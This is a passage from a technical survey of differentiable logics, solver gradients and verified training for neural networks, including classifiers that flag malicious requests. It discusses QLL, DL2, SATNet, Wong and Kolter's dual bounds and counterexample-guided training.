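The maximum avoids the problem in this example only because *f* is larger than 1 − *m*. If *m* were 0.6 and *f* were 0.3, the maximum would be 1 − *m* = 0.4, and the entire gradient would go into lowering the malicious score. The flag score would get no gradient, even though it would be further from the blocking threshold. DL2's implication doesn't help either. Its loss in the original example is max(*m* − *f*, 0) = 0.2, which is 1 minus the Łukasiewicz value and so has the same slopes with the signs reversed.

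Labelling the request removes the ambiguity. If a person has labelled it malicious, *m* is fixed at 1 and all three formulas reduce to *f*. Training on −log *f* is then ordinary cross-entropy, so the rule adds nothing for labelled requests. It can still be useful for unlabelled requests and for the other points in a region, where the developer could treat *m* as a constant when computing the gradient so that only the flag score changes. The rule then depends on the malicious score being right, and a malicious request that mistakenly gets a low score has little effect on training.

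The choice of formula also affects false alarms. For a request that is almost certainly harmless, with *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.02, the Łukasiewicz slope in *f* is still 1, so training raises its flag score as strongly as that of a request with *m* = 0.8. With the product formula, the slope in *f* equals *m*, which is only 0.05 here. A classifier that sees mostly harmless traffic would therefore probably do better with the product formula.

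### What a low loss should mean

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, call a differentiable logic adequate if its loss can stand in for the rule. This requires soundness, meaning that a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the rule, and completeness, meaning that a network that satisfies the rule has a low loss.

DL2 has both properties at exactly zero, since Fischer and colleagues proved that its loss is 0 if and only if the rule holds. The loss can be exactly 0 in practice because DL2 clips satisfied comparisons to zero. For example, a flag score of 0.9 and a malicious score of 0.8 give max(0.8 − 0.9, 0) = 0. Capucci and colleagues consider the result of little use because, they argue, the loss is never exactly 0 in practice, but that claim is too strong. Flinkow and colleagues attribute DL2's weaker results partly to its gradients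 vanishing once a rule is satisfied, which happens because the loss reaches zero.

A better objection is that small positive values of DL2's loss are hard to interpret. For example, under the rule "the malicious score is at most 0.5, or the flag score is at least 0.9", scores of 0.8 and 0.6 violate each part by 0.3, but DL2 multiplies the two violations, so the loss is only 0.09. Averaging over examples loses more information. An average loss of 0.01 could mean that every request has a loss of 0.01, or that one in 100 has a loss of 1 and the rest have none.

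Łukasiewicz logic is unsound because a rule can have the best possible value, 1, without being true. If two statements each have value 0.5, their "or" has value 1, although neither is fully true. Affeldt and colleagues also list the logic as not adequate relative to ordinary true-or-false logic. Gödel and product logic do better on rules built only from "and" and "or". In both, the "or" of two statements has value 1 only if at least one of them does, and the "and" only if both do. So if an atom counts as true only at 1, such a rule has value 1 exactly when it holds. This can fail when a rule contains "not", because in both logics the negation of a statement has value 0 unless the statement has value exactly 0. A statement with value 0.5 does not count as true, so its negation should hold, but the negation has value 0.

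### The construction of Quantitative Linear Logic

A network also needs useful gradients from every part of a rule. Gödel's "and" takes the minimum of its two parts, so only the lower part receives a gradient. A connective is shadow-lifting if improving either part always improves the whole. It is associative if the grouping of the parts makes no difference, and idempotent if "*A* and *A*" has the same value as *A*. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no "and" on the real numbers can have all three properties.

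Every differentiable logic therefore lacks some desirable property. Gödel logic lacks shadow-lifting. DL2 lacks idempotence, since *a* + *a* is twice *a*. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in their logic, so the value of an "and" with three or more parts depends on how a developer groups them. Their logic is based on Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for properties of signals that change over time.

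Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) gives up idempotence but limits the damage. Its values are losses that run from −∞ (true) to +∞ (false), and a rule holds if its loss is at or below zero. "Not *a*" is −*a*, and "if *a* then *b*" is *b* − *a*. The logic follows the pattern of linear logic, which Girard introduced in the 1980s and which treats statements as resources that a proof cannot copy or discard freely. Linear logic has two kinds of "and". In QLL, the one for independent statements is addition, as in DL2, and the one for statements that share the same context is

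*a* and *b* = (1/*p*) log(exp(*pa*) + exp(*pb*)).

The matching "or" is −(1/*p*) log(exp(−*pa*) + exp(−*pb*)). As the parameter *p* grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two losses and "or" approaches the smaller. For finite *p*, the loss of "*A* and *A*" exceeds the loss of *A* by log(2)/*p*, which is 0.69 for *p* = 1 and 0.14 for *p* = 5.

Suppose one part of an "and" is violated, with a loss of 1, and the other holds with room to spare, with a loss of −1. With *p* = 1, QLL's combined loss is 1.13, and its gradient gives the violated part a weight of 0.88 and the satisfied part 0.12. With *p* = 5, nearly all the weight goes to the violated part. DL2 would clip the second loss to zero and give that part no gradient. QLL continues to increase the margin of parts that already hold, which leaves more room for error at points the search has missed.

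Capucci and colleagues also build a proof system in which each proof has a numerical value instead of being valid or invalid. The value of a rule is the highest value that any proof of it can reach. They prove that, at a given input, this equals exp(−loss), so a loss of zero gives a value of 1. In the malicious-request example, a loss of 0.2 gives 0.82. If the flag score rises to 0.9, the loss falls to −0.1 and the value rises to 1.11. Every value of the loss therefore has a logical meaning, whereas DL2's theorem covers only zero.

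This result is weaker than the word "adequate" suggests. Capucci and colleagues define the degree to which a network satisfies a rule as exp(−loss), so a low loss means a high degree by definition. Their theorem links that degree to proofs, but a developer usually wants to know whether the rule is true or false. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a QLL rule is true exactly when its loss is at or below zero in the hard limit, where *p* is infinite. For the finite *p* used in training, they acknowledge having no rigorous bound that connects the loss to whether the rule is true. The softened "and" is cautious because it is never below the larger of the two losses, but the softened "or" can understate a violation. With *p* = 1, two statements that are each violated by 0.5 have an "or" loss of −0.19, which wrongly suggests that at least one of them is true.

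### Which logics produced verifiable networks

Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with QLL, DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST, and 340 of their own photographs of dice. They then used the complete verifier Marabou to try to prove each rule for every image within a small distance of a test image, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The table shows the average share of cases proved over five training runs, with the hardness of STL and QLL set to 5. The "no logic" networks were trained in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples.

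| Rule | Data | No logic | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class scores above a fixed threshold | MNIST | 2.0% | 24.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Correct class scores highest | MNIST | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Correct class outscores the other group (clothing or footwear) | Fashion-MNIST | 19.0% | 31.0% | 25.8% | 87.2% |
| Never predict two opposite faces of a die | Dice | 12.4% | 13.5% | 73.5% | 69.7% |
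| Predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces | Dice | 6.2% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 14.7% |

QLL's clearest advantage is on the clothing and footwear rule, where the verified share reached 97.4% with *p* = 1. Ordinary accuracy was about two or three percentage points lower than for the network trained without logic. STL does about as well as QLL on two of the rules, so the results don't support Flinkow and colleagues' statement that QLL achieved substantially higher verification rates than any competing logic on every rule. The two tie on the first rule because it has no "and" or "or", so both give the same loss. On the fourth, STL is slightly ahead in the table, and the best settings of the two are almost equal, at 82.4% for STL and 82.9% for QLL.

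Some results also varied widely between runs. QLL's average of 46.0% on the second rule has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and DL2's average of 10.4% has one of 21.6. The dice test set contains only 68 photographs. The fuzzy logics did no better than ordinary training on the two rules where the table shows a clear failure, scoring 0% on the second rule and between 2.9% and 5.9% on the last.

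The missing baseline on the second rule is adversarial training without logic. Write *s*ᵢ for the score of class *i* and *s*_c for the score of the correct class. In QLL, the requirement that the correct class score at least as high as class *i* has the loss *s*ᵢ − *s*_c. With *p* = 1, joining these requirements for all ten classes gives

log Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ − *s*_c) = −log(exp(*s*_c) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)),

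which is exactly the cross-entropy. With *p* = 5, it is the cross-entropy of the scores multiplied by five, divided by five. So on this rule, QLL training is close to the adversarial training that researchers were already using before differentiable logics. The experiment shows that QLL is a better translation of the rule than DL2 or the fuzzy logics, but it can't show that writing the rule in logic helped. The clothing and die rules are better tests of that, since ordinary class labels do not state them directly.

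It is also unclear which feature of QLL explains its performance. Flinkow and colleagues could not separate the effect of an unbounded range of losses from that of the softened connectives, and they did no tuning for individual logics. Affeldt and colleagues, discussing an earlier comparison by Flinkow and coauthors, argue that experiments alone cannot give a principled answer to which logic suits training. Even so, the experiments revealed a failure in how the fuzzy losses guide the search for violations, which the algebra does not show directly.

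### Why zero loss at the searched points proves nothing

The network trained with Gödel logic appeared to follow the second rule when it was tested with the same logic. An attack guided by the Gödel loss failed to find a violation for 94.7% of test images. When Flinkow and colleagues repeated the attack on the same network, guided by the QLL loss instead, it failed for only 0.3%. Marabou then proved the rule for none of the images it checked on this network and ran out of time on only 0.4%, so it found counterexamples for nearly all of them.

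A search can miss violations if the loss is flat where it starts. Suppose a rule requires the score |*x*| − 0.1 to be at least 0 for every *x* between −1 and 1. The rule is false because the score is negative near *x* = 0. If the search starts at *x* = 0.5, the DL2 loss, max(0.1 − |*x*|, 0), and its slope are both 0, so the search stays there and reports no violation. The QLL loss, 0.1 − |*x*|, is −0.4 at the same point but increases towards *x* = 0. Two steps of 0.25 take the search to *x* = 0, where the loss is 0.1 and the rule fails.

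Training uses the logic's loss both to search for violations and to correct the network. If the search finds only points with zero loss, the network gets no correction, even if a violation lies close by. This could explain some of QLL's advantage, since its searches probably found worse violations to train on. A useful follow-up would be to train networks with each logic but choose the training points with the same strong attack. If the gap between the logics then narrowed, developers could keep the simpler losses and improve only the search.

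Better guidance reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because a search that follows the slope of the loss can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one. Random sampling is even weaker. In the network trained without logic, 94.0% of random points near the test images satisfied the second rule, but Marabou couldn't prove the rule for any image. The logical theorems don't solve the problem either, because the result of Capucci and colleagues applies to one input at a time, and they leave "for all" to the adversarial search.

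### One specification for training and verification

Developers have to state a rule once for training and again for verification, and the two statements can differ. Vehicle is a specification language that compiles both versions from the same text. The developer declares the network, the dataset and the size of the region, then writes the rule with ordinary connectives and quantifiers. Vehicle checks the types, including the dimensions of the network's inputs and outputs. It can then produce a loss for training, queries for a verifier such as Marabou, and code for an interactive theorem prover. In the theorem prover, the developer can use the verified property in a proof about a larger system.

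This supports a cycle that Flinkow and colleagues call continuous verification. The developer trains on the loss and sends the finished network to the verifier. If the proof fails, the developer retrains the network, possibly adding the verifier's counterexamples to the training data, and verifies it again. Verification is slower than training. In the QLL experiments, it took almost nine days on one machine, compared with less than four for training, although the networks had only two small convolutional layers and two fully connected ones.

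A higher-level language is also much easier to read than the queries that verifiers accept. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness rule that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. VNN-LIB also cannot load a dataset or refer to more than one network at a time, so a developer who wanted to prove a property involving both a malicious-request classifier and a separate flagging classifier would have to merge them into one network first. CAISAR, another specification platform, handles several networks and connects to more verifiers than Vehicle, but its types cannot express the dimensions of a network's inputs.

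A verifier cannot prove that a rule is "0.8 true", so the developer has to choose a true-or-false version of the malicious-request rule for it to prove. One option is "if the malicious score *m* is at least 0.5, the flag score *f* is at least 0.9". The solver then checks whether any input in the region has *m* ≥ 0.5 and *f* < 0.9. A request with both scores at 0.7 is a counterexample, even though the Łukasiewicz loss for "if malicious, then flag" is zero there. If the developer trains on the version with thresholds instead, the DL2 loss at that point is (0.7 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.04, so training would still push the scores toward satisfying the rule.

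Using one text for both purposes prevents the developer from accidentally training on one rule and verifying another, but the rule can still be wrong. For example, two published Vehicle specifications of robustness treat ties differently. The one in Cordeiro and colleagues' paper requires the correct class to score strictly higher than every other class, while the one in *Adequate Losses* also accepts an equal score. The developer of a safety classifier must likewise decide how to treat scores exactly at the threshold.

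### Machine-checked definitions

An error in the translation would be hard to notice. If a developer swapped the formulas for "and" and "or", training would run normally and the loss would fall, but the network would learn a different rule. Such slips are easy to make. For example, one equation in *Adequate Losses* swaps the symbols for QLL's softened "and" and "or" compared with the paper's table.

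Affeldt and colleagues reduced this risk by defining the logics in Rocq, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof. They put DL2, STL and the fuzzy logics in a single language whose types rule out badly formed formulas, then proved which properties each logic has. They also found and fixed errors in the literature and supplied missing parts of earlier proofs about shadow-lifting. The STL proof needed L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding the limit of a ratio, which they had to add to Rocq's mathematical library.

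The results confirm that none of these logics has every desirable property. STL becomes associative and idempotent if its hardness parameter goes to infinity, but is then no longer shadow-lifting. DL2 is adequate and shadow-lifting but not idempotent. Affeldt and colleagues also give DL2 a sound proof system, which lets a developer derive one rule from another and know that the derivation still holds in the numerical translation.

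A developer could use these definitions to check the formulas in a training library, though the proofs do not cover the library's code or its floating-point arithmetic. They also do not cover quantifiers, which Affeldt and colleagues left out of the language to keep it simple. So in a rule such as "for every activation vector in this region, if the request is malicious, flag it", the search during training and the verifier afterwards still have to handle the "for every" part.

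## Gradients through optimisation and satisfiability solvers

A differentiable logic replaces a rule with a smooth formula. The alternative is to give the rule to a solver, a program that finds the best answer its constraints allow, and calculate how that answer changes with the network's outputs. For convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one, the answer usually has a true gradient. When the solver's variables can only be true or false, its answer stays constant and then jumps as the network's outputs change, so training needs a substitute gradient.

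### Differentiating a convex solver's answer

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, turned a convex solver into a layer of a neural network. Earlier layers supply the numbers that define a quadratic program, and the layer outputs the *z* that minimises

½*z*ᵀ*Qz* + *q*ᵀ*z* subject to *Az* = *b* and *Gz* ≤ *h*.

A made-up guardrail shows how the gradient works. A network produces a flag score *a*, a rule requires a score of at least *h*, and the solver picks the closest score that obeys the rule. It therefore minimises ½(*z* − *a*)² subject to *z* ≥ *h*. The best *z* satisfies two equations, part of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

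*z* − *a* − λ = 0 and λ(*h* − *z*) = 0.

Here λ ≥ 0 is the constraint's dual variable, which is zero unless the constraint affects the solution. With *a* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.3, the solution is *z* = 0.3 and λ = 0.1.

Implicit differentiation uses the fact that the new optimum must satisfy the same equations after a small change in *a* or *h*. The changes therefore obey

d*z* − d*a* − dλ = 0 and (*h* − *z*)dλ + λ(d*h* − d*z*) = 0.

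Since *h* − *z* is 0 and λ is 0.1, the second equation gives d*z* = d*h*. The output *z* therefore changes by the same amount as the rule's minimum *h*, and its slope in the learned score *a* is zero. If *a* were 0.5, the constraint would have no effect, λ would be 0 and the slope would be 1. So whenever the rule overrides the network, the corrected score passes no gradient back to the network. A developer who wants the network to learn the rule could penalise λ, which equals the size of the correction and has a nonzero slope in *a* when the rule applies a correction.

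At *a* = 0.3, both λ and *h* − *z* are zero, so the second equation becomes 0 = 0 and the slope is undefined. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) lists conditions that rule out such cases, including that no constraint has both quantities equal to zero and that the linear system has a unique solution. Amos and Kolter prove that such points have measure zero if *Q* is positive definite and the rows of *A* are independent. In *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019), Agrawal, Amos and colleagues use a least-squares solution at these points, which they call a heuristic. In the example, the smallest least-squares solution gives a slope of one half, between the slopes of 0 and 1 on the two sides.

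Agrawal and colleagues also made these layers easier to use. Developers write a convex problem in ordinary notation, and the software converts it to a standard form, solves it and differentiates the result. The problem must have a unique solution. Any solver for the standard form will work, because the method differentiates the conditions that hold at the optimum instead of the steps taken to reach it.

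Exact solving limits the size of the layer because the computation grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. Amos and Kolter found fewer than 1,000 variables practical. The backward pass adds almost no computation because it reuses a matrix factorisation from the solver.

### The gradient of the optimal value

Verification needs the lowest score in a region, which is the optimal value of a minimisation problem. Its gradient is easier to find than the gradient of the point that attains it. For the guardrail example, the Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint:

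½(*z* − *a*)² + λ(*h* − *z*).

At the optimum the second part is zero, so the Lagrangian equals the optimal value *V*. A small change in *h* also moves *z*, but that has no first-order effect because the Lagrangian is flat in *z* there. Any change in λ is multiplied by *h* − *z*, which is zero when the constraint is active. (When it is inactive, λ stays at zero.) Only the direct effect of *h* remains, so

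d*V*/d*h* = λ.

In the example, *V* is 0.005 and λ is 0.1. Raising *h* from 0.30 to 0.31 raises *V* by 0.00105, close to the predicted 0.001. Solvers that return dual variables provide this gradient without solving another linear system.

The optimal value can also have a useful gradient when the solution doesn't. In a linear program, a small change in costs usually leaves the solution at the same corner, and a larger one makes it jump to another. The optimal value changes continuously throughout, as the linear safety head's lowest score did.

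### Dual solutions as certificates

Suppose a verifier wants the smallest possible score *x* and has derived two constraints, *x* ≥ 0.3 and *x* ≥ 0.1. The answer is 0.3. To prove it through the dual, one picks non-negative weights λ₁ and λ₂ that sum to 1 and adds up the weighted constraints:

*x* = λ₁*x* + λ₂*x* ≥ 0.3λ₁ + 0.1λ₂.

The best choice, (1, 0), gives a lower bound of 0.3. The poor choice, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.2, which is loose but sound. Either bound proves that the score exceeds a threshold of 0.15, but only the first proves that it exceeds 0.25.

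A dual solver can therefore stop early without producing a false proof, as long as its weights meet the dual's conditions. Stopping early is unsafe for a solver that searches over *x* itself. If it stopped at *x* = 0.35, the developer might conclude that the score never falls below a threshold of 0.32, although it can be as low as 0.3. A dual solver can also give a false bound if its weights break the conditions. For example, the weights (1.1, 0) sum to more than 1 and give a bound of 0.33.

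Stopping early still affects training. At (0.5, 0.5), half the gradient goes to the constraint *x* ≥ 0.1, although tightening that constraint slightly would not change the true minimum. The gradient is correct for the loose bound but only partly helps raise the lowest score.

Anyone can check a dual certificate without trusting the program that found it. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (Kim and Pilanci, 2026) uses such certificates to prove bounds on two mathematical constants, raising one lower bound from 1.28 to 1.2937. Language-model agents proposed the convex problems, and a separate calculation checked each dual point, with an allowance for rounding and small violations of the dual conditions. But the dual point certifies a bound only for the convex problem. Proving the bound on the constant also requires every added constraint to be valid, which the paper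 supports with mathematical arguments reviewed by a person. A neural-network verifier also needs both a valid relaxation and a valid dual point.

### Wong and Kolter's dual network

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained image classifiers on a dual bound. They replaced each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative with the triangle between zero, the input and a straight line above both. A linear program then gives the lowest score in the relaxed network. Solving one for every image and competing class would take too long, so they wrote down a dual solution directly.

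A single backward pass computes the bound. It starts with the output weights and sets the coefficient at each ReLU in turn. A unit that is on throughout the region keeps the coefficient that reaches it, and one that is off throughout gets zero. For an uncertain unit with input limits *l* and *u*, the pass multiplies a negative coefficient by *u*/(*u* − *l*) and a positive one by a number α. Any α between 0 and 1 satisfies the dual's conditions and therefore gives a sound bound.

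In the earlier two-unit classifier, the output coefficients are 1 and −1. The first unit is always on. The second has limits of −0.5 and 1.5, so its coefficient becomes −0.75. Passing these numbers through the first layer gives input coefficients of 0.25 and 1.75. The bound is

0.5 + (0.25 × 1 + 1.75 × 0.5) − 0.5 × (0.25 + 1.75) − 0.375 = 0.25.

The terms are the output bias, the contribution of the box's centre, the most that moving within the box can subtract, and the slack in the upper line for the second unit. The result matches the CROWN and zonotope bounds.

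If the score is instead ReLU(*x*) + 1 and *x* runs from −1 to 2, the dual bound is 1 − α, while the true minimum is 1. Setting α to 0 would give the exact minimum. Wong and Kolter always set α to *u*/(*u* − *l*), which is ⅔ here and gives a bound of ⅓. Their choice makes the upper and lower lines parallel, as in the DeepZ zonotope rule.

Training minimises the verified loss computed from these bounds. The last three columns of the table describe the networks trained this way. The attack is projected gradient descent, and ε is the largest permitted change to each input value.

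| Dataset | ε | Test error, ordinary training | Test error | Error under attack | Proved limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| House numbers | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The true worst-case error lies between the last two columns, so the MNIST bound is at most 1.71 percentage points too high. The attack caused an 81.68% error rate on the MNIST network with ordinary training. The drawback is that ordinary error rose, more than doubling on Fashion-MNIST.

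Computing the limits for each ReLU was also slow. The method sends one extra example through the network for every input dimension, plus one for every uncertain unit. Training the MNIST network for 100 epochs took about five hours, which Wong and Kolter estimated was 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. A 4,096-dimensional activation vector would need 4,096 extra examples, plus those for the uncertain units.

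Wong and Kolter also propose using the bound after deployment. For each new input, the verifier tries to prove that the predicted class stays the same throughout the surrounding box. If an attacker has moved a correctly classified input by at most ε and changed its class, the box around the new input contains the original, which has a different class, so the proof must fail. Flagging every input whose proof fails therefore catches all such attacks, but it also flags some harmless inputs. A safety classifier could send flagged requests for closer review, but a reworded jailbreak could easily move the activations by more than ε.

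### SATNet

Satisfiability solvers look for true-or-false values that make a formula true. They usually work with clauses, such as "not malicious, or flagged", which are true if at least one part is true. MAXSAT solvers look for values that make as many clauses true as possible. In a guardrail, a network could estimate facts about a request, and such a solver could apply the rules to reach a decision. The network is difficult to train because the decision doesn't change smoothly with the estimates.

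Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, replace each true-or-false variable with a unit vector and compare it with a fixed "truth" vector. Variable *i* has the vector *v*ᵢ, and *S* is a matrix of learned clause weights with columns *s*ᵢ. The layer minimises

Σᵢⱼ (*s*ᵢ · *s*ⱼ)(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ), with every *v*ᵢ of length 1.

This is a semidefinite relaxation of MAXSAT. The algorithm updates one vector at a time, turning it to point directly away from the weighted sum of the others. To get back to true or false, it draws a random plane through the origin and calls a variable true if its vector is on the same side as the truth vector. The probability of this is

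*p*ᵢ = arccos(−*v*ᵢ · *v*_truth)/π.

If the only clause is "not malicious, or flagged" and a network gives a malicious probability of 0.8, the malicious vector lies 36 degrees from the truth vector. The update places the flag vector halfway between them, at 18 degrees, which gives a flag probability of 0.9. For any malicious probability *m*, the flag probability in this example is (1 + *m*)/2. Its slope in *m* is ½, so training can use an error in the final decision to correct the malicious score.

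During training, SATNet uses the probabilities without random rounding and differentiates the relaxed solution implicitly. This gives the true gradient of the relaxed problem, but the original MAXSAT problem has no such gradient. The clause weights are real numbers learned from examples, so they need not correspond to any rule a person could read.

Wang and colleagues trained the SATNet layer on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules. It solved 98.3% of 1,000 test puzzles, while a convolutional network that was also given the positions of the blank cells solved 15.1%. SATNet did equally well when the input bits of every puzzle were scrambled in the same way, which suggests that it had learned the constraints and not the layout of the grid. In a harder version, the puzzles were images of handwritten digits, and a second network was trained together with SATNet to read them. The combined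 system solved 63.2% of these puzzles, compared with the 74.7% expected from a perfect Sudoku solver given the usual error rate for reading digits.

### The leaked Sudoku labels

The visual result depended on labels that the network was not supposed to have. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023) found that the training loss covered every cell, including those already filled in. The filled cells add nothing to the loss when the puzzle is given as numbers, because the layer copies them to the output. When the puzzle is given as images, the loss on those cells supplies the label for each image.

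Chang and colleagues removed the filled cells from the loss and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0%, while accuracy on the numerical version stayed at 97.6%. Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten seeds failed completely, and average accuracy was 11.9%. In the two successful runs, the network learned to read digits from the leaked labels before the layer began to solve puzzles.

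They also tried a simpler task, in which a network reads one digit and the layer learns a fixed one-to-one relabelling. Some settings did no better than chance, though careful tuning raised accuracy to 99%. So a gradient through the whole system does not ensure that its middle parts learn the intended concepts. A guardrail trained only on "block" and "allow" labels might similarly never learn a meaningful malicious score. It would be safer to label some requests for that score directly and test the score separately.

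### Keeping an exact solver in the forward pass

Three other devices keep the exact solver and change only the gradient.

The interpolated gradient works with any solver that picks the answer *y* with the lowest total cost *w* · *y*, and needs no access to its inner workings. Let *d* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*. Training calls the solver again with the costs *w* + δ*d*, for some positive δ, and uses

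(*y*(*w* + δ*d*) − *y*(*w*))/δ

as the gradient for *w*. Suppose allowing a harmful request costs 0.2 and blocking it costs 0.7, so the solver allows it. With a loss of 1 for allowing and δ = 1, the new costs are 1.2 and 0.7, and the second call blocks the request. The gradient is −1 for the cost of allowing and 1 for the cost of blocking. A descent step of size 0.3 changes the costs to 0.5 and 0.4, and the solver now blocks. If δ were 0.4, the second call would still allow the request and the gradient would be zero.

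The formula is the true gradient of a different loss,

(1/δ) × [lowest cost under *w* + δ*d* − lowest cost under *w*].

Both terms in the brackets are optimal values, and the gradient of each with respect to its costs is the answer that achieves that value. In the example, the substitute loss replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp of width δ. The ramp can understate the loss because, if the cost of allowing is lower by only 0.01, the substitute loss is 0.01 but the solver still allows the request.

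The straight-through estimator is simpler. The forward pass rounds a number *x* to *y* = 1 if *x* is positive and to *y* = 0 otherwise. The backward pass ignores the rounding and uses

∂loss/∂*x* ≈ ∂loss/∂*y*.

This gradient differs from that of the rounded function, which is zero almost everywhere, and it can point the wrong way. If the loss is 3*y*² − 2*y*, the best integer value of *y* is 0, with a loss of 0. But the slope there is −2, so training increases *x* until *y* becomes 1 and the loss rises to 1. The slope is then 4, which pushes *x* back down.

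The last method uses conflict information from a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles formulas that combine logic with, for example, arithmetic. Suppose a guardrail should block a request exactly when it concerns a dangerous substance and asks for instructions. The network estimates that the substance is dangerous but that the request doesn't ask for instructions, so the solver allows it. If the correct label is "block", the solver can identify a conflict core, a set of statements that cannot all be true under the rules. Here the core contains "block" and "no instructions", but not the estimate about the substance.

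Training can then correct only the estimates in the core. A simple version uses a gradient of +1 for the raw score of an estimate in the core that is currently true, −1 for one that is currently false, and 0 for everything else. SMTLayer (2023) is a network layer based on this kind of conflict information. However, a core does not show which of its members is wrong. Suppose the network wrongly classifies a history question about nerve gas as a request for instructions, and the label is "allow". The core contains both this estimate and the correct estimate about the substance, so the update lowers the scores of both.

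| Device | Forward pass | Backward pass | What anyone can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | Approximate | True gradient of the relaxed problem | The rounded answer, if the real rules are known |
| Interpolated gradient | Exact | True gradient of a substitute loss | The answer, and a proof that it is optimal if the solver supplies one |
| Straight-through estimator | Exact | Not a true gradient | The rounded answer |
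| Conflict core | Exact | Not a true gradient | The core, which proves a conflict under the rules |

Even the exact entries in the last column apply to one request at a time. If the solver enforces "if malicious, then flag", every decision follows from the network's estimates, but those estimates can be wrong. To prove that the guardrail flags every input in a region, a verifier has to analyse the network that feeds the solver as well.

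### Failed searches and unsatisfiable formulas

Some recent SAT solvers use gradients for the search itself. *TurboSAT* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries many assignments of true and false at once on a graphics processor. One matrix multiplication counts how many parts of each clause an assignment makes true. The assignment satisfies the formula if the lowest count is at least one. The training objective is a smooth version of this lowest count, and the straight-through estimator carries its gradient back to the assignments. A conventional solver then starts from the values of a few variables in the most promising assignments.

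One pass through the clauses is enough to check a successful assignment exactly, even if the gradient was crude. If no assignment in the batch works, Dai and colleagues call the problem "indeterminate". For example, the four clauses "*a* or *b*", "*a* or not *b*", "not *a* or *b*" and "not *a* or not *b*" cannot all be true. Every assignment satisfies exactly three of them, so a gradient search could run indefinitely with 75% of the clauses satisfied. One can try all four assignments of two variables, but 300 variables have about 10⁹⁰ assignments.

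*GaloisSAT* (Kim, Portner and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to unsatisfiable formulas. It scores each clause with the "or" of product logic, using variables rounded to 0 or 1. Without rounding, a clause with two parts at 0.5 would score 0.75, although neither part is true. The backward pass uses the gradient of a softened choice between 0 and 1.

For satisfiable formulas, the solver fixes the variables for which its confidence is highest and passes the rest to 100 conventional solvers running in parallel. With Kissat as the conventional solver, this method solved all 179 satisfiable problems from a 2024 competition, compared with 157 for Kissat alone. The comparison favours the new method because the Kissat baseline ran on a single thread. Of the partial assignments tested, 5.59% could not be extended to a full solution, even though every formula had one. An UNSAT answer after fixing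 some variables therefore does not show that the original formula is unsatisfiable.

To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, Kim and colleagues choose the seven variables about which the model is least confident and create a subproblem for each of the 128 possible combinations of their values. Conventional solvers must then show that every subproblem is unsatisfiable. The gradient helps decide where to split the problem, but the proof comes from the exhaustive search. The method solved 178 of 214 unsatisfiable problems, up from 167 for Kissat alone. It improved the competition's time score by a factor of 1.29 on these problems, compared with 8.41 on satisfiable ones.

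Since a safe classifier produces an unsatisfiable query, gradient-guided search is likely to help more with finding counterexamples than with proving safety.

When a neural solver finds no solution, one may still exist. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (Komissarov, 2026) studies a neural Sudoku solver that gradually rules out digits and outputs a grid only if it passes an exact check, so it cannot output a wrong answer, however badly the network was trained. But the solver found no answer for 43 of 180 hard puzzles, all of which had solutions. In all 43, the network's first pass had ruled out a digit that the solution needed, and better search did not help. Combining the network's answers on relabelled and rearranged copies of each puzzle solved all 180. An ordinary exact solver takes well under a millisecond on a typical puzzle of this kind.

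Similarly, a developer could use a neural network to guess values of α between 0 and 1 for Wong and Kolter's bound, and keep the guess that gives the tightest bound. A bad guess would only loosen the bound.

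## Learning from counterexamples and sampled verdicts

Some verifiers return only a verdict and, if the specification fails, a counterexample, with no bound or dual solution to differentiate. A developer can still train with such a verifier by using its counterexamples as training data. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

### The loop and when it ends

The developer trains the classifier, runs the verifier, adds any counterexample to the training data with its correct label, and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists. If the verifier is sound, the final network meets the specification throughout the region, including at points that never appeared in training.

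The loop may never end, though. Suppose a classifier's score is *x* + *b*, which must be at least 0 for every *x* from 0 to 1, and *b* starts at −1. The verifier returns the midpoint of the failing interval, 0.5, and training raises *b* to −0.5, just enough to correct that point. The next counterexample is 0.25, which raises *b* to −0.25. Each round halves the failing interval, but *b* never reaches the required value of 0.

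Either of two small changes fixes this example. If the verifier returns the worst point, *x* = 0, one round is enough. If training instead requires a score of at least 0.1 at each counterexample, *b* goes from −1 to −0.4, −0.1 and then 0.05, and the loop ends after three rounds.

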